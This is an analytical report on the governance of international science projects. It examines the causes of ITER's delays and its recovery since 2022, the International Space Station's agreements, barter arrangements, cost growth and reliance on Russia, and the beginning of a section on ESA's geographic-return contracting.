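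In January 2022, the French regulator refused to let the ITER Organization start welding the sectors together. It was concerned about the misshapen joints, radiation protection for workers, and whether the structure under the tokamak could carry the load. Crews still lowered the first module into the pit that May, because the lift could be reversed. In September the ITER Organization stopped assembling sectors, and crews later lifted the module out and dismantled it.

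To repair the bevels, welders added metal to the edges, mostly by hand, and technicians cut it back to the correct shape with portable milling machines developed for the job. They had fully repaired four sectors by mid-2025. For the shields, workers stripped off the old pipes and coating and ground away two millimeters of the panel near the welds. They checked the panels for cracks, welded on pipes of a more corrosion-resistant steel and tested them for leaks in a vacuum chamber. Seven sets of shields went to India for repair, and South Korea made two new ones, according to Mugglehead.

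Crews resumed assembling modules in September 2024, two years after they had stopped. They lowered a repaired module into the pit in April 2025, almost three years after the first attempt.

### Separating the causes

The pandemic cannot explain most of ITER's delay, because the planned start had already moved from 2016 to 2025 before Covid-19. The pandemic closed factories, delayed shipping and made it harder to inspect parts during manufacture, and the ITER Organization lists it first among the reasons for abandoning the 2025 date. But it also lists technical difficulty, optimistic planning and quality problems in "design, manufacturing, and project culture".

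The cracked pipes look like an ordinary manufacturing failure. South Korea alone was responsible for the shields, so the component was not split between countries, and a national reactor project could have had the same problem with a supplier.

The joints are harder to classify. Separate manufacturers in Europe and South Korea had trouble with the same feature, which suggests that the work was very difficult or that the central specifications and inspections were inadequate. No one had built a vessel like this before. ITER's tokamak has nearly ten times the volume of the largest existing ones, and large steel structures distort when welded. But dividing the work between two groups of manufacturers left crews with two sets of errors to reconcile along the same seams. The ITER Organization also had to answer to the regulator for the finished vessel, though it had no contract with any of the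 factories.

A French national project would also have faced licensing delays, since the same regulator would have asked about the same welds. It is difficult to say how much delay the regulator's refusal caused, because the damaged sectors and shields needed repair anyway, and crews could not have welded them properly during the repairs.

Shared control is easiest to identify as a cause of delay in the early years, because only an international project spends most of four years choosing a site and dividing up the work. If the 2013 reviewers were right about the Council, shared control also caused part of the slip from 2016 to 2020. In June 2013, for example, a design dispute stopped work on the reactor's foundations for eight months, according to Science, although single-owner projects also have such disputes.

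The change from beryllium to tungsten also has mixed causes. There were good technical reasons for it, including beryllium's toxicity and its tendency to trap tritium. But manufacturers had already finished more than half of the shield blocks that carry the wall panels, so engineers must now adjust the thickness of the panels to fit them. Several members had completed full-scale beryllium prototypes, and work has begun on tungsten replacements. Such a late change would have cost any owner money, but ITER must also get agreement from each of the members that share the wall.

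### The recovery since 2022

Pietro Barabaschi took office on 17 October 2022, a month after assembly stopped, according to the ITER Organization's *31st ITER Council*. He reorganized the central staff, renegotiated major contracts and began rebuilding relations with the regulator. The ITER Organization's *2023 ITER Annual Report* credits the new management with developing methods to repair the sectors and shields and signing the repair contracts. All seven domestic agencies helped prepare the new baseline, which depends on when they deliver their parts.

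Managers also made the plan more cautious. In June 2023 they added a facility to test some of the giant magnets at their operating temperature, about 4 degrees above absolute zero, because a faulty coil would be extremely hard to replace after installation. Two and a half years later they had nearly finished the facility, partly by borrowing equipment intended for the reactor.

The results have been good so far. The project measures them with two indices:

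- The schedule performance index is the budgeted value of the work completed divided by the budgeted value of the work planned by that date.
- The cost performance index is the budgeted value of the work completed divided by what it actually cost.

Barabaschi gives ITER a schedule index of 1.0 and a cost index of 1.1 for 2024 and 2025. A project would have those values if it finished all the work planned for a year, budgeted at €100 million, and spent €91 million. ITER completed 30 percent more work in 2024 than in any earlier year and kept up that rate in 2025. In November 2025 the Council noted that both indices were above 1.0, meaning that ITER was slightly ahead of schedule and under budget (ITER Organization, 2025).

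Both indices measure progress against Baseline 2024, which already allowed for the repairs, so they are not evidence that ITER is recovering the years it lost before. The plan was especially easy to meet in 2024, because the managers submitted it when the year was almost half over. The cost index may also miss some overspending. If it values members' parts at their agreed credit, a domestic agency could run far over budget without affecting it.

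Progress in the assembly hall is more convincing because anyone can count the modules. In 2021, crews needed 18 months to assemble and install one. The module that went into the pit in April 2025 took seven and a half months, and the next, in June, took six and a half. Crews prepare two at a time, so at that speed one should be ready about every three months, which is roughly what happened. The sixth was in place by the end of July 2026, almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), and crews lowered the seventh on 25 and 26 November.

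The seventh module was the first to go between two modules already in the pit. With its lifting gear it weighed about 1,400 tonnes, and at the tightest point it had 48 millimeters of clearance on each side. More than 100 people worked on the operation in three shifts over about 24 hours. Voltgrid News notes that the ITER Organization expects to install the last two modules by early spring 2027, while NucNet says the second quarter.

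The regulator has also become more accommodating. It agreed to exempt the vessel from French rules based on a European directive for pressure equipment, and the exemption should save time and money, according to the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026). The ITER Organization had argued that the rules suited the vessel badly because it mainly has to withstand electromagnetic forces. It has also proposed that the regulator authorize the reactor in stages, requiring more evidence at each one.

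The members achieved all this under the same treaty and voting rules, so those rules did not make good management impossible. But the work also changed. During the 2010s, progress depended on factories that answered to seven domestic agencies. Since 2024 it has depended more on assembly at the site, where the ITER Organization directs its own contractors. Some of the improvement may come from this shift toward central control, and some from crews getting better at a job they repeat nine times.

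The most difficult test of the repairs will be welding the sectors together in the pit, and crews have not yet joined any of them. Under a new method, they will position all nine sectors and then weld all the joints at the same time. The regulator has to give permission before they start, and in 2025 the ITER Organization still had to submit one of the two required technical dossiers, the one on the vessel itself.

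## The International Space Station: one lead agency and a system of barter

The International Space Station is a laboratory in low Earth orbit. The United States, Russia, Canada, Japan and a group of European states supplied its modules, and crews assembled them there between 1998 and 2011. Unlike ITER's members, the station's partners own separate pieces of it and have a lead partner instead of a central body. The lead partner is the United States, which acts through its space agency, NASA.

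### Three layers of agreement

Fifteen states signed the Intergovernmental Agreement in Washington on 29 January 1998. Eleven of them are European and count as one partner, with the European Space Agency (ESA) acting for them, so the station has five partners. The treaty establishes who leads, who owns what and who pays, and an annex lists what each partner will supply. The Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad, contains the full text as *Agreement among the Government of Canada, Governments of Member States* (1998).

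Under the treaty, NASA has a memorandum of understanding with each of the other four partners. The memoranda contain the percentages and most of the decision rules. NASA is a party to all four, so the treaty protects the other agencies from deals made without them. NASA and a partner need another agency's written consent to change any passage in their memorandum that sets out that agency's rights or duties.

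The lowest layer consists of implementing arrangements, which cover particular exchanges such as a launch in return for hardware. They must be consistent with the memoranda, which must be consistent with the treaty. Every state must ratify a change to the body of the treaty, but two agencies can change an arrangement themselves. NASA and ESA amended one of their arrangements twice in its first five years.

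### How the partners decide

The treaty makes the United States responsible for managing the whole program, for making the pieces work together and for the overall safety rules. Each of the other partners manages its own contribution and can settle design questions that concern only its own hardware, unless the agreed program documents already cover them.

NASA and ESA's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the National Aeronautics and Space Administration* sets out how they handle disagreements. During construction, a board with a NASA chair controlled the station's requirements, interfaces and order of assembly. The chair had to make every effort to reach consensus but could decide without it. ESA could then appeal to a committee chaired jointly by the two agencies. Until the appeal ended, ESA did not have to apply the decision to its own modules, but NASA could go ahead with its own.

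Operations come under the Multilateral Coordination Board, where all five agencies sit. Its members aim for consensus, and if they cannot reach it in the time available, the NASA chair decides. There are three limits on this power:

- A partner that objects can ask for consultations, and meanwhile need not apply the decision to its own modules.
- The chair cannot impose a decision on political questions, which go to consultation only.
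- The board cannot take away rights that a memorandum gives a partner, such as its share of laboratory space.

Letting a company from a country outside the partnership use a laboratory is a political decision that requires the consent of all five partners. A separate panel with a rotating chair approves crew members, also by consensus. In an emergency in orbit, NASA decides if there is no time to agree.

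These rules apply to Russia too, although it has a special position. The memorandum between NASA and RSA, the Russian Space Agency, gives the NASA chair the same power to decide as the European memorandum does. Russia's position differs in that it keeps all the laboratory space and power in its own modules, pays their running costs, certifies their safety, and operates a second control center in Moscow. Like any partner, it can withhold cooperation on its own modules during a dispute. Because one of those modules helps to steer the station and keep it in orbit, a Russian refusal would be harder to work around than a European one.

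### Ownership and money

Each partner registers the modules it provides as its own space objects, owns them, and has legal jurisdiction over them and over its nationals anywhere on the station. An American in the Japanese laboratory, for example, remains under American jurisdiction.

Each partner also pays for what it has promised to supply, so if Japan's laboratory costs more than planned, Japan pays the difference. The treaty calls for the partners to keep exchanges of money to a minimum, and the Congressional Research Service (2003), which advises the US Congress, reported that there were none apart from payments to Russia. The partners therefore need no common construction budget and no unit of account like ITER's.

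The partners' funding commitments are limited, because every financial obligation depends on "the availability of appropriated funds". A partner need only make its best efforts to get the money from its legislature, and consult the others if it has trouble. When France signed, it declared that its share of the common running costs could not exceed what its own budget procedures allowed. A state can also leave with a year's notice. If Canada left, it would have to ensure that the United States could keep using Canadian robotic equipment, and it would be compensated for anything it handed over. The treaty does not require the other partners to keep their equipment available if they leave.

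### Who gets to use what

Russia's modules are outside the sharing formula. The other four partners divide the rest of the station as follows:

| | Use of its own laboratory space | Use of the others' laboratory space | Share of power, crew time and common running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 97.7% | 46.7% of the European and Japanese laboratories | 76.6% |
| Japan | 51% | — | 12.8% |
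| Europe | 51% | — | 8.3% |
| Canada | Has no laboratory | Equivalent of 2.3% of all three partners' space | 2.3% |

Europe and Japan each paid for a whole laboratory and gave up 49 percent of it. In return, they get power, cooling, air and communications, mostly from NASA. Canada earned its 2.3 percent by supplying the robotic arm and related equipment that assemble and maintain the station. According to the Canadian Space Agency, Canada had spent about 2.2 billion Canadian dollars to build and operate its contribution by 2017.

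To divide crew time, the partners first set aside the hours needed for the station's upkeep, then apply the percentages to what is left. They divide seats in a similar way. The memoranda assumed a crew of seven, with three seats for Russia and four for everyone else. Europe's 8.3 percent share of those four would have given it one seat in about every three crews, and Canada would have had one in about every eleven.

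The percentages in the last column also determine what each partner owes for running the station as a whole. These common costs include planning, operating the control centers, and launching crews and supplies. They exclude the upkeep of each partner's own modules and its experiments. If a partner fails to pay its share, the others can discuss reducing its allocation.

Partners can sell or exchange any part of their allocations on terms they work out between themselves, and keep the proceeds. They have also traded for equipment. For example, ESA gave Canada 5 percent of the time on its fluid-physics apparatus in return for a device that protects the apparatus from vibration.

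### Paying the bill with cargo flights

Europe began to owe its share of the common costs once its laboratory, Columbus, was working. Columbus joined the station in February 2008, according to ESA's *ATV history*. SpaceNews reported in 2014 that NASA and ESA put Europe's share at about €150 million a year. Since that share is 8.3 percent, the figure implies common costs of about €1.8 billion a year for the four partners together.

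ESA paid in deliveries instead of cash. Its uncrewed freighter, the Automated Transfer Vehicle, brought fuel, food and water and pushed the station back up when its orbit sank. Five flights covered Europe's bills until 2017. If the bill was €150 million a year over that nine-year period, the flights canceled about €1.35 billion of debt, or €270 million each.

The flights' cost to Europe is less clear. ESA asked its members for €1.376 billion for 2009 to 2012, mainly to build four of the freighters, according to an earlier SpaceNews report. That would be up to €344 million per freighter, but the request also covered other station work and left out the cost of developing the vehicle. Europe may have spent more than it owed, but it spent the money on its own industry, which was a large part of the attraction.

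ESA decided to stop after the fifth freighter and had to find something else that NASA wanted. In January 2013 the two agencies agreed that Europe would build the service module, which provides propulsion and power, for NASA's new Orion crew capsule. ESA committed €455 million, as SpaceNews reported at the time, or almost exactly three years of dues. Physics Today's *Europe to provide Orion's first service module* (2014) gives those years as 2018 to 2020. Dettmann (2017), in *Orion European Service Module Development Status and NASA/ESA cooperation*, called the module only a partial offset, so Europe may have owed more.

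This barter made NASA dependent on a European delivery. William Gerstenmaier, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, said the arrangement "puts ESA on the critical path, and we don't do that lightly". NASA protected itself by keeping the intellectual property rights, so that an American company could take over later modules.

Barter requires both sides to want the trade, which has recently been a problem. In October 2025, ESA asked companies to carry up to 5,000 kilograms of cargo to the station by 2028, a deadline so close that only American suppliers could realistically meet it. ESA canceled the request that December. European Spaceflight's *ESA Strikes New Deal with NASA for Its CSOC Commitments* reports that in January 2026 ESA outlined a different deal, under which new European cargo craft would help cover what ESA owes.

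ESA's stated reasons for preferring barter include work for European industry and American launch prices fixed in advance. *No Exchange of Funds*, a 1999 ESA article by Veldhuyzen and Grifoni, estimated that the early deals had brought European industry more than €300 million of work. In one deal, ESA bought NASA a giant cargo plane from Airbus, and in return NASA carried 450 kilograms of European equipment on the space shuttle. ESA acknowledges that such deals expose it to its partners' delays.

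### Damage and liability

Article 16 of the treaty sets up a cross-waiver of liability, in which each state gives up claims against the others for damage from station activities. The waiver also covers the states' contractors, users and employees, and each state must write it into its own contracts. If a European freighter hit the Japanese laboratory, for example, Japan would have to pay for its own repairs. Without the waiver, Japan could sue, and every company that worked on the freighter would need insurance against claims worth billions.

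The waiver does not apply to deliberate misconduct, intellectual property disputes or claims by injured people and their families. States also remain liable to outsiders, for example if debris falls on a country that is not a partner.

### Few interfaces, one integrator

The partners' modules are largely independent. As NASA (2013) describes it, they plug into central systems for power, communications, cooling and air, and share standard hatches, docking mechanisms, voltages and equipment racks. ESA can rearrange the inside of its Columbus module without asking Japan. If a change affects a connection, NASA is responsible for making the two sides fit. At ITER, the central body must settle such a change through the members' domestic agencies.

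Some of this advantage comes from the station's shape. Engineers can divide a row of laboratories at the hatches, but ITER's ring-shaped vessel has no equally simple dividing point. A lead partner would have sped up decisions at ITER, but the vessel's sectors would have been just as hard to weld.

NASA's position also let it change deals after they were made. In 1999 it told ESA to build one cupola, a module with windows, instead of two. ESA was also building two connecting modules in exchange for the launch of Columbus, and NASA later had it redesign them, partly so that they could take over functions from NASA's planned living quarters. ESA received compensation, which included no longer having to build most of a set of refrigerators, but it had to renegotiate with its Italian partner and increase the project's budget.

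### The 2001 cut

NASA had agreed to provide living quarters for four people and a vehicle that could bring at least four home in an emergency. With the Russian equipment, these would have allowed a crew of seven. In 2001 it emerged that the station would cost far more than the limit Congress had set by law. The Bush administration decided to stop construction at a stage called "core complete", with a crew of three, according to the Congressional Research Service.

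This reduced research proportionally much more than it reduced the crew, because upkeep takes roughly the same time whatever the size of the crew. If upkeep occupied two and a half people, a crew of seven would have four and a half left for research, and a crew of three would have half a person. Flight International reported that Europe would get 100 minutes of research a week and Canada 30. At their agreed percentages, the four partners would share only about 20 hours a week.

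Europe, Canada and Japan had already spent about $8.2 billion of a planned $11 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2002). They owned their hardware, but it was of little use without American power and enough crew to operate it. Their legal case was also weak, because the canceled items were NASA's own, NASA's promise to supply them depended on funding, and the treaty provided for arbitration only if the parties agreed to it.

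The rule that each partner pays for its own overruns therefore did not fully protect the other partners. The United States paid for its overruns until its government refused to spend more, and part of the shortfall then fell on the other partners, who lost research time.

The three agencies called the situation "unacceptable", and ESA and Canada wrote to Congress and the State Department, according to Furniss. The Congressional Research Service (2001) recorded that ESA confirmed at a November 2001 meeting that it would keep its commitments and said it expected NASA to do the same. ESA's members nevertheless withheld 60 percent of their station funding until NASA clarified its plans. Japan postponed its laboratory to 2007, FlightGlobal reported.

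In December 2002 the heads of the five agencies agreed in Tokyo to study ways to enlarge the crew, according to *ISS partners agree to increase crew size* (2002). The effect of the pressure is hard to judge, because the administration had left open the possibility of a larger crew if NASA got its costs under control. The partners later agreed to launch all the planned modules and aim for a crew of probably six by 2009. Two Russian Soyuz capsules could evacuate six people, the Sun Journal explained, so the larger crew would depend on Russia instead of the American rescue vehicle.

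## The International Space Station: cost growth and dependence on Russia

In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan told NASA to build a permanently occupied space station within a decade and to invite other countries to join. NASA estimated the cost at $8 billion. By 2002 its estimate for completing assembly was about $30 billion, excluding the shuttle flights that carried most of the parts.

### What each estimate covered

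The station's cost is hard to trace because NASA kept changing what it counted. The Congressional Research Service's *NASA's Cost Estimates For The U.S. Portion of the Space Station* lists the agency's figures up to 2001 and what each one covered. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, gave higher figures in *Space Station* (1993) and *International Space Station* (1998). The last rise in the table comes from GAO's *Space Station* (2002).

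| Date and source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1984, NASA | $8 billion in 1984 dollars | Development of a crewed base and two automated platforms. No launches, NASA salaries or operations |
| May 1993, NASA | $31.3 billion | Station Freedom, the design of the time, through 2000. Apparently includes shuttle launches |
| May 1993, GAO | $43 billion | The same design through 2000, with costs NASA had omitted. At least $78 billion more through 2027 |
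| November 1993, NASA | $17.4 billion | Development of the redesigned station from late 1993 to the end of assembly, with experiments. No launches, NASA salaries, later operations or past spending |
| 1998, GAO | $95.6 billion | All American costs of developing, assembling and operating the station, including shuttle flights |
| 2002, GAO, citing NASA | $30 billion, up from $25 billion | Roughly the same scope as the $17.4 billion |

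Few of these figures can be compared directly. The fairest comparison for the early years counts only research and development, in 1984 dollars. On that basis, the estimate rose 81 percent in three years, from $8 billion to $14.5 billion by 1987. Canada, Europe and Japan did not sign until 1988, so they can hardly have caused that rise. NASA then shrank the design. In 1989 it expected to spend $13 billion, also in 1984 dollars, on a single base that would at first hold four people instead of eight, with half the electrical power and without the two platforms in the earlier plan.

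Much of the 1993 drop in the estimated cost, from $31.3 billion to $17.4 billion, came from a change in what the estimate covered. Congress had already appropriated over $11 billion for Freedom. If the $31.3 billion included that money, as it seems to have, about $20 billion remained to be spent. The new estimate was only slightly lower than that, and it left out launch costs.

After 1993 the station's scope stayed fairly constant. Counting only from then, the cost estimate grew by 72 percent, from $17.4 billion to about $30 billion. GAO warned that even the later figure might be unreliable, because NASA's accounts were too poor to check it against.

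In NASA's budget for 2001, the station's estimated cost depended heavily on what was counted. Development alone was estimated at $24.1–26.4 billion. Including shuttle support during assembly and NASA's own staff raised the total to $40–43 billion, and adding operations and shuttle flights after assembly raised it to $72–77 billion. None of these totals included the other partners' spending, and Smith (2003), in *Space Stations*, noted that no reliable figure existed for Russia's.

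### Annual budgets, weak estimates and a struggling contractor

Congress funds NASA one year at a time. When the station was going to cost too much in the next few years, NASA usually redesigned or postponed part of it, which could raise the total cost. In 1987, for example, it split the station into two phases. The first would cost $12.2 billion instead of $14.5 billion, but the two together would cost $16 billion. Other redesigns followed, some of them prompted partly by the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, and NASA never launched any part of Freedom.

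In 1993, the White House and Congress tried to stop the redesigns by limiting the program to $2.1 billion a year and $17.4 billion in total, though neither limit was law. GAO's *Space Station* (1997) describes how NASA continued to report that it was within the limits. Managers moved $462 million from research to construction. They dropped the centrifuge, which was important for research, from the budget and redefined the end of assembly to exclude it. They also did not count money for Russian delays toward the limits. GAO concluded that the limits were of questionable value as a control.

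Cost analysts supporting a 2001 task force on the station's finances thought NASA's habit of managing to annual budgets was perhaps the largest single cause of cost growth. Managers who postpone work to stay within a year's budget still have to pay their engineers and contractors in the meantime. NASA's rules required an estimate of the total cost over the station's life, but the program had not prepared one. When a large amount of postponed work came due in 2001, the station's projected cost rose by almost $5 billion within months.

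Some of the early estimates were also poor. NASA expected the station's flight software to need 500,000 lines of code and ended up with 1.5 million. It planned to use computer simulations to check that the parts would work together, then found serious problems when it tested them on the ground. In 1997 it added a seven-person rescue vehicle, at about $1.5 billion, after deciding that Russia's Soyuz capsules could not safely bring home a sick or injured astronaut.

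Late drawings, late parts, rework and mistakes at Boeing, the American prime contractor, had put its contract $355 million over budget by July 1997. NASA withheld a performance payment of nearly $34 million. That October it let Boeing adopt a new baseline, which reset the reported overrun to zero. Against the old baseline, the overrun had reached about $450 million by February 1998. By 2001 NASA expected it to be $1.14 billion when the contract ended.

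### One vote in the House and an invitation to Russia

In June 1993 the House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 against an amendment to end the station. According to *NASA's Space Station Program* (Smith, 2001), NASA had not finished the cheaper design that President Bill Clinton had ordered, so members voted without knowing what form the program would take. A week later a second attempt to cancel the station failed by 24 votes.

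On 2 September the White House announced that Russia would become a partner. The two governments now planned in effect to merge their space station programs. When NASA published its new design, called Alpha, five days later, it was already out of date, because it would have used some Russian hardware bought under contract.

The voting record only weakly supports the argument, made by some people, that Clinton's decision saved the station by giving it a foreign-policy purpose that attracted votes in Congress. The station had survived the June votes without Russia as a partner. The Senate vote shortly after the announcement was the closest of the eight held there between 1991 and 1998, although the station still won by 19. The House margin widened to 325 to 98 by June 2000, but by then two modules were in orbit, which also made cancellation less attractive.

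Clinton's main motive seems to have been to persuade Russia to follow international limits on missile exports. The White House announced on the same day that Russia had agreed to do so. Smith adds that the administration wanted to support Russia economically and politically.

NASA said the partnership would also benefit the station, with completion a year earlier, 25 percent more usable space, more electricity and room for six people instead of four. It also promised a saving of $2 billion, which it subtracted from the $19.4 billion estimate for Alpha to get the $17.4 billion cost limit. That limit therefore depended from the start on Russia delivering on time. The United States agreed to pay Russia $400 million, later $473 million, for its cooperation. Other contracts brought NASA's payments to about $800 million.

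### The late service module

Russia supplied the first two modules the station needed to support a permanent crew. NASA paid for Zarya, which provided early power and steering. Russia was supposed to pay for Zvezda, the service module, which contained living quarters and the systems that would take over steering.

Russia's government did not give its space industry enough money to finish Zvezda on time. NASA became worried in late 1995, and senior Russian officials repeatedly promised to solve the problem, but in the fall of 1996 Russia formally told NASA the module would be late.

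NASA prepared a three-step plan. It would first build a temporary module to handle Zvezda's steering and propulsion. If the delay continued, it would consider replacing Zvezda permanently. In the worst case, the United States and the other partners would take over the rest of Russia's duties, including resupply flights and crew rescue. The first step alone required $300 million from elsewhere in NASA's budget. By February 2001, the estimated cost of protecting the station against Russian failure had reached $1.3 billion, including a propulsion module that NASA later canceled.

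Zarya and an American connecting module, Unity, reached orbit in late 1998. Assembly then stopped for 19 months, until Zvezda launched in July 2000. The first long-term crew moved in that November. The delay did give engineers more time for the ground tests that uncovered the integration problems.

The Congressional Research Service recorded a delay of five months for Zarya and 19 for Zvezda. Russian industry built both modules, but Zarya had reliable funding, which suggests that the main problem was the Russian budget rather than the factories. The evidence is limited because it covers only two modules, and Zvezda was the more demanding one. Each station partner pays for its own hardware, so NASA could not simply cover Russia's shortfall without changing that arrangement.

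By 1997 GAO expected most or all of the promised savings to disappear. NASA could not say how much of the later cost growth came from each cause, but we can estimate a rough upper limit for Russia's share. The planned end of assembly slipped by 46 months, which at GAO's estimate of about $100 million a month comes to $4.6 billion. If Russia caused the entire delay, its share would be $5.9 billion, including $1.3 billion for protection against Russian failure. That is less than half of the $13 billion by which the cost estimate grew between 1995 and 2002. Russia's actual share was probably well below this limit, since Boeing was also behind schedule and NASA kept postponing work to save money.

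### Keeping the station occupied

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts aboard. NASA did not fly another shuttle until July 2005. Russia's Soyuz capsules, which had mainly served as lifeboats, now carried every long-term crew to the station and back. Russia's Progress freighters brought supplies but held much less than a shuttle, so the partners cut the crew from three to two. Construction stopped because most of the remaining parts could fly only on the shuttle.

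Without Russia, the partners would have had to leave the station empty during those years, and they might have lost it with nobody aboard to make repairs. No calculation of the savings from Russian membership includes this benefit, which may have been worth more than the $2 billion NASA originally promised.

The United States became even more dependent when it retired the shuttle in July 2011. Until SpaceX's Crew Dragon carried its first astronauts in May 2020, Soyuz was the only way for anyone to reach the station. NASA bought seats for its own astronauts and for those of Europe, Canada and Japan, and by 2020 it was paying about $90 million a seat. American decisions created much of this dependence. The United States retired the shuttle long before a replacement was ready, and in 2001 it had shelved the rescue vehicle that would have reduced its need for Soyuz.

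### Why the two segments need each other

The station has a Russian segment and an American one, which includes the European and Japanese laboratories. American solar arrays generate most of the electricity, and the Russian segment uses some of it. The American segment also has four gyroscopes, spinning wheels that keep the station pointing the right way without using fuel.

Each gyroscope can absorb only a limited amount of turning force. When the gyroscopes approach their limit, thrusters, mainly Russian ones, have to fire so that the gyroscopes can reset. The station also sinks slowly because of the thin air at its altitude, and Zvezda's engines or a docked Progress push it back up. The Americans would struggle to control the station without this Russian work, and the Russians would not have enough power for normal operations if the Americans stopped supplying it.

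Ownership further complicates any separation, because the United States owns Zarya, which sits inside the Russian segment and connects Zvezda to the rest of the station. The partners would also need to undo the cable and pipe connections that crews have made over more than 25 years.

The agencies also need each other's staff. SpacePolicyOnline's *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter Due to Russian Segment Air Leak* explains that at least one person from NASA and one from Roscosmos, Russia's space agency, must be aboard at all times. Each agency therefore carries a member of the other's crew on its spacecraft, so that if an accident grounded either vehicle, the next crew would still include someone from each agency.

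NASA has reduced its dependence on Russia since 2020. It has its own transport for crews, and two American cargo ships have raised the station's orbit, Northrop Grumman's Cygnus in 2022 and SpaceX's Dragon in 2024. These cargo ships are useful backups, but they do not replace everything that Zvezda does.

### Threats to leave

After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but exempted the station. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister under US sanctions, suggested that American astronauts could use a trampoline to get there. In May he said that Russia would reject an American request to keep the station operating after 2020. In 2015 Russia agreed to continue until 2024.

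The strain worsened after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Rogozin, by then head of Roscosmos, asked who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if the West ended cooperation. In July his successor, Yuri Borisov, told President Vladimir Putin that Russia would leave the station "after 2024". But that same month, NASA and Roscosmos signed an agreement to carry each other's crews.

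Borisov's wording did not commit Russia to a date, and Russia never gave the one year's notice that the treaty requires. In April 2023 it agreed to stay until 2028 (Morris, 2023, *Russia will continue supporting the International Space Station until 2028*). By January 2025 Borisov was talking about bringing the station down around 2030. Xataka On attributed the change to Roscosmos's budget problems.

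Russia had good reasons to stay. It had no other station for its cosmonauts, and leaving would have meant giving up a program in which it was still an essential partner. Its threats to leave probably had some political value at home and in negotiations, but they kept the other partners from planning confidently beyond the next Russian deadline. Each time the departure date approached, Russia postponed it.

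### The station in late 2026

NASA and Roscosmos agreed in July 2026 to operate the station through 2030. Less than a year earlier, Roscosmos head Dmitry Bakanov had said they would run it only until 2028 before starting to bring it down, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). The agencies have also extended their crew exchanges to 2030 at NASA's request. Anadolu Ajansı's *Rusya ve ABD'nin ISS'ye karşılıklı uçuş programı 2030'a uzatıldı* reported in October that Russia was discussing a further extension to 2032 with its partners.

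Russia still plans to start launching its own station in 2028, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, *俄副总理：俄正在与伙伴国讨论国际空间站延期运行至2032年的问题*, 2026). The war has also made Russia's contribution less certain. In August a Ukrainian missile strike damaged the plant that assembles Soyuz rockets (Lapointe, *Ukraine Strikes Rocket Factory Critical to Russia's Space Program*, 2026).

The most serious technical problem is in Zvezda, where a small tunnel between the crew's quarters and a docking port has leaked air since 2019. NASA told Congress in March 2026 that the leaks had stopped. They returned within weeks, and by early June the station was losing about two pounds (0.9 kilograms) of air a day.

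Roscosmos decided on 5 June to cut away a bracket so that its crew could inspect a suspected crack. NASA thought this could put the structure at greater risk and told five of the seven people aboard to shelter in a docked Dragon capsule. Roscosmos, which was responsible for the module, then decided to call off the work, and NASA strongly supported that decision. The two agencies had already disagreed about how dangerous the leaks were. Crews now close the hatch between the Russian and American segments whenever anyone opens the tunnel, with each crew on its own side.

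A repair seemed to have worked by August, when Dexter (2026) reported in *Российский модуль МКС больше не теряет воздух* that NASA had confirmed the seal, but it did not last. In late October, Wicho (2026) cited the space journalist Anatoly Zak in *Una pertinaz fuga de aire deja prácticamente fuera de servicio* as saying that the partners would stop using the tunnel to unload cargo. Freighters would dock elsewhere first, then move to the rear port to deliver fuel and raise the station's orbit.

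Bakanov denied that Russia was mothballing anything, according to Kommersant's *Глава «Роскосмоса» опроверг сообщения о консервации модуля «Звезда» на МКС* (2026). The two accounts may be compatible. Bakanov's deputy said the tunnel was at 200 to 250 millimeters of mercury, a third of normal air pressure or less, while refueling and orbit-raising continued. Crews do not need to enter the tunnel for either job.

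When the station retires, its operators will have to guide more than 400 metric tons of hardware into a remote part of the ocean. NASA once planned to use Russian freighters for this, but has since hired SpaceX to build a special vehicle under a contract worth up to $843 million. The vehicle should arrive in mid-2029, according to *International Space Station prepares for new commander, heads into final five years*. NASA will therefore rely less on Russia for the final descent than it has for routine control of the orbit.

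The station cost NASA roughly $3 billion a year in the early 2020s, including crew and cargo flights. KWBU's *NASA is decommissioning the ISS. It's asking businesses to take its place* (2026) reported that NASA wants to spend less by renting space on commercial stations and asked companies for proposals in October 2026. None of them has a replacement ready. GAO's *Low-Earth Orbit* (2026) found that NASA had not assessed how likely a gap between stations is or how long it might last, or documented how it would decide whether to extend the station again.

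Congress may decide first. House and Senate negotiators agreed in December 2026 on a bill to extend the station's operations through 2032, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *NASA Authorization Act of 2026 Ensures U.S. Will Remain Global Leader* (2026). An earlier Senate draft would also have barred NASA from bringing the station down until a commercial replacement was working, Scientific American reported. Both chambers still have to pass the bill, and American law cannot oblige Russia to keep Zvezda running for another two years.

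## The European Space Agency: contracts in proportion to contributions

The European Space Agency (ESA), Europe's partner in the space station, has 23 member states and spends most of the money they contribute on contracts with their industries. According to ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution*, the agency and its predecessors have always applied geographic return, which means awarding contracts to each country's industry in proportion to that country's contribution. Governments that build military aircraft together divide the work in a similar way, but ESA's rules are more detailed.

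### Programs that members must join and programs they choose

ESA's founding treaty, the ESA Convention (reprinted in Slovenia's official gazette, Uradni list, 2024), requires every member to take part in the agency's mandatory activities. These are mainly the science program, basic technology research and general services. Members pay for them in proportion to national income, and they account for about 20 percent of members' contributions, according to ESA. The other 80 percent goes to optional programs, including rockets, Earth observation and human spaceflight, where each state decides how much to contribute.

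Governments make very different choices about which optional programs to fund. ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025) lists what each government pledged at the ministerial meeting in Bremen in November 2025. Italy pledged €835 million to exploration, more than twice as much as France. France pledged €537 million to operating the Ariane 6 rocket, more than three times as much as Germany. Spain is the only subscriber to one €325 million cluster of Earth observation work. Total pledges to the exploration program fell almost €800 million short of the €3.8 billion ESA had asked for.

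### How ESA calculates a state's return

*Annex V* of the ESA Convention, available online from Japan's space agency, JAXA, defines a state's return coefficient as its share of contracts divided by its share of contributions. The ideal is 1, but a state with that coefficient still gets back less than it paid, because ESA spends some of the money on its own staff and sites.

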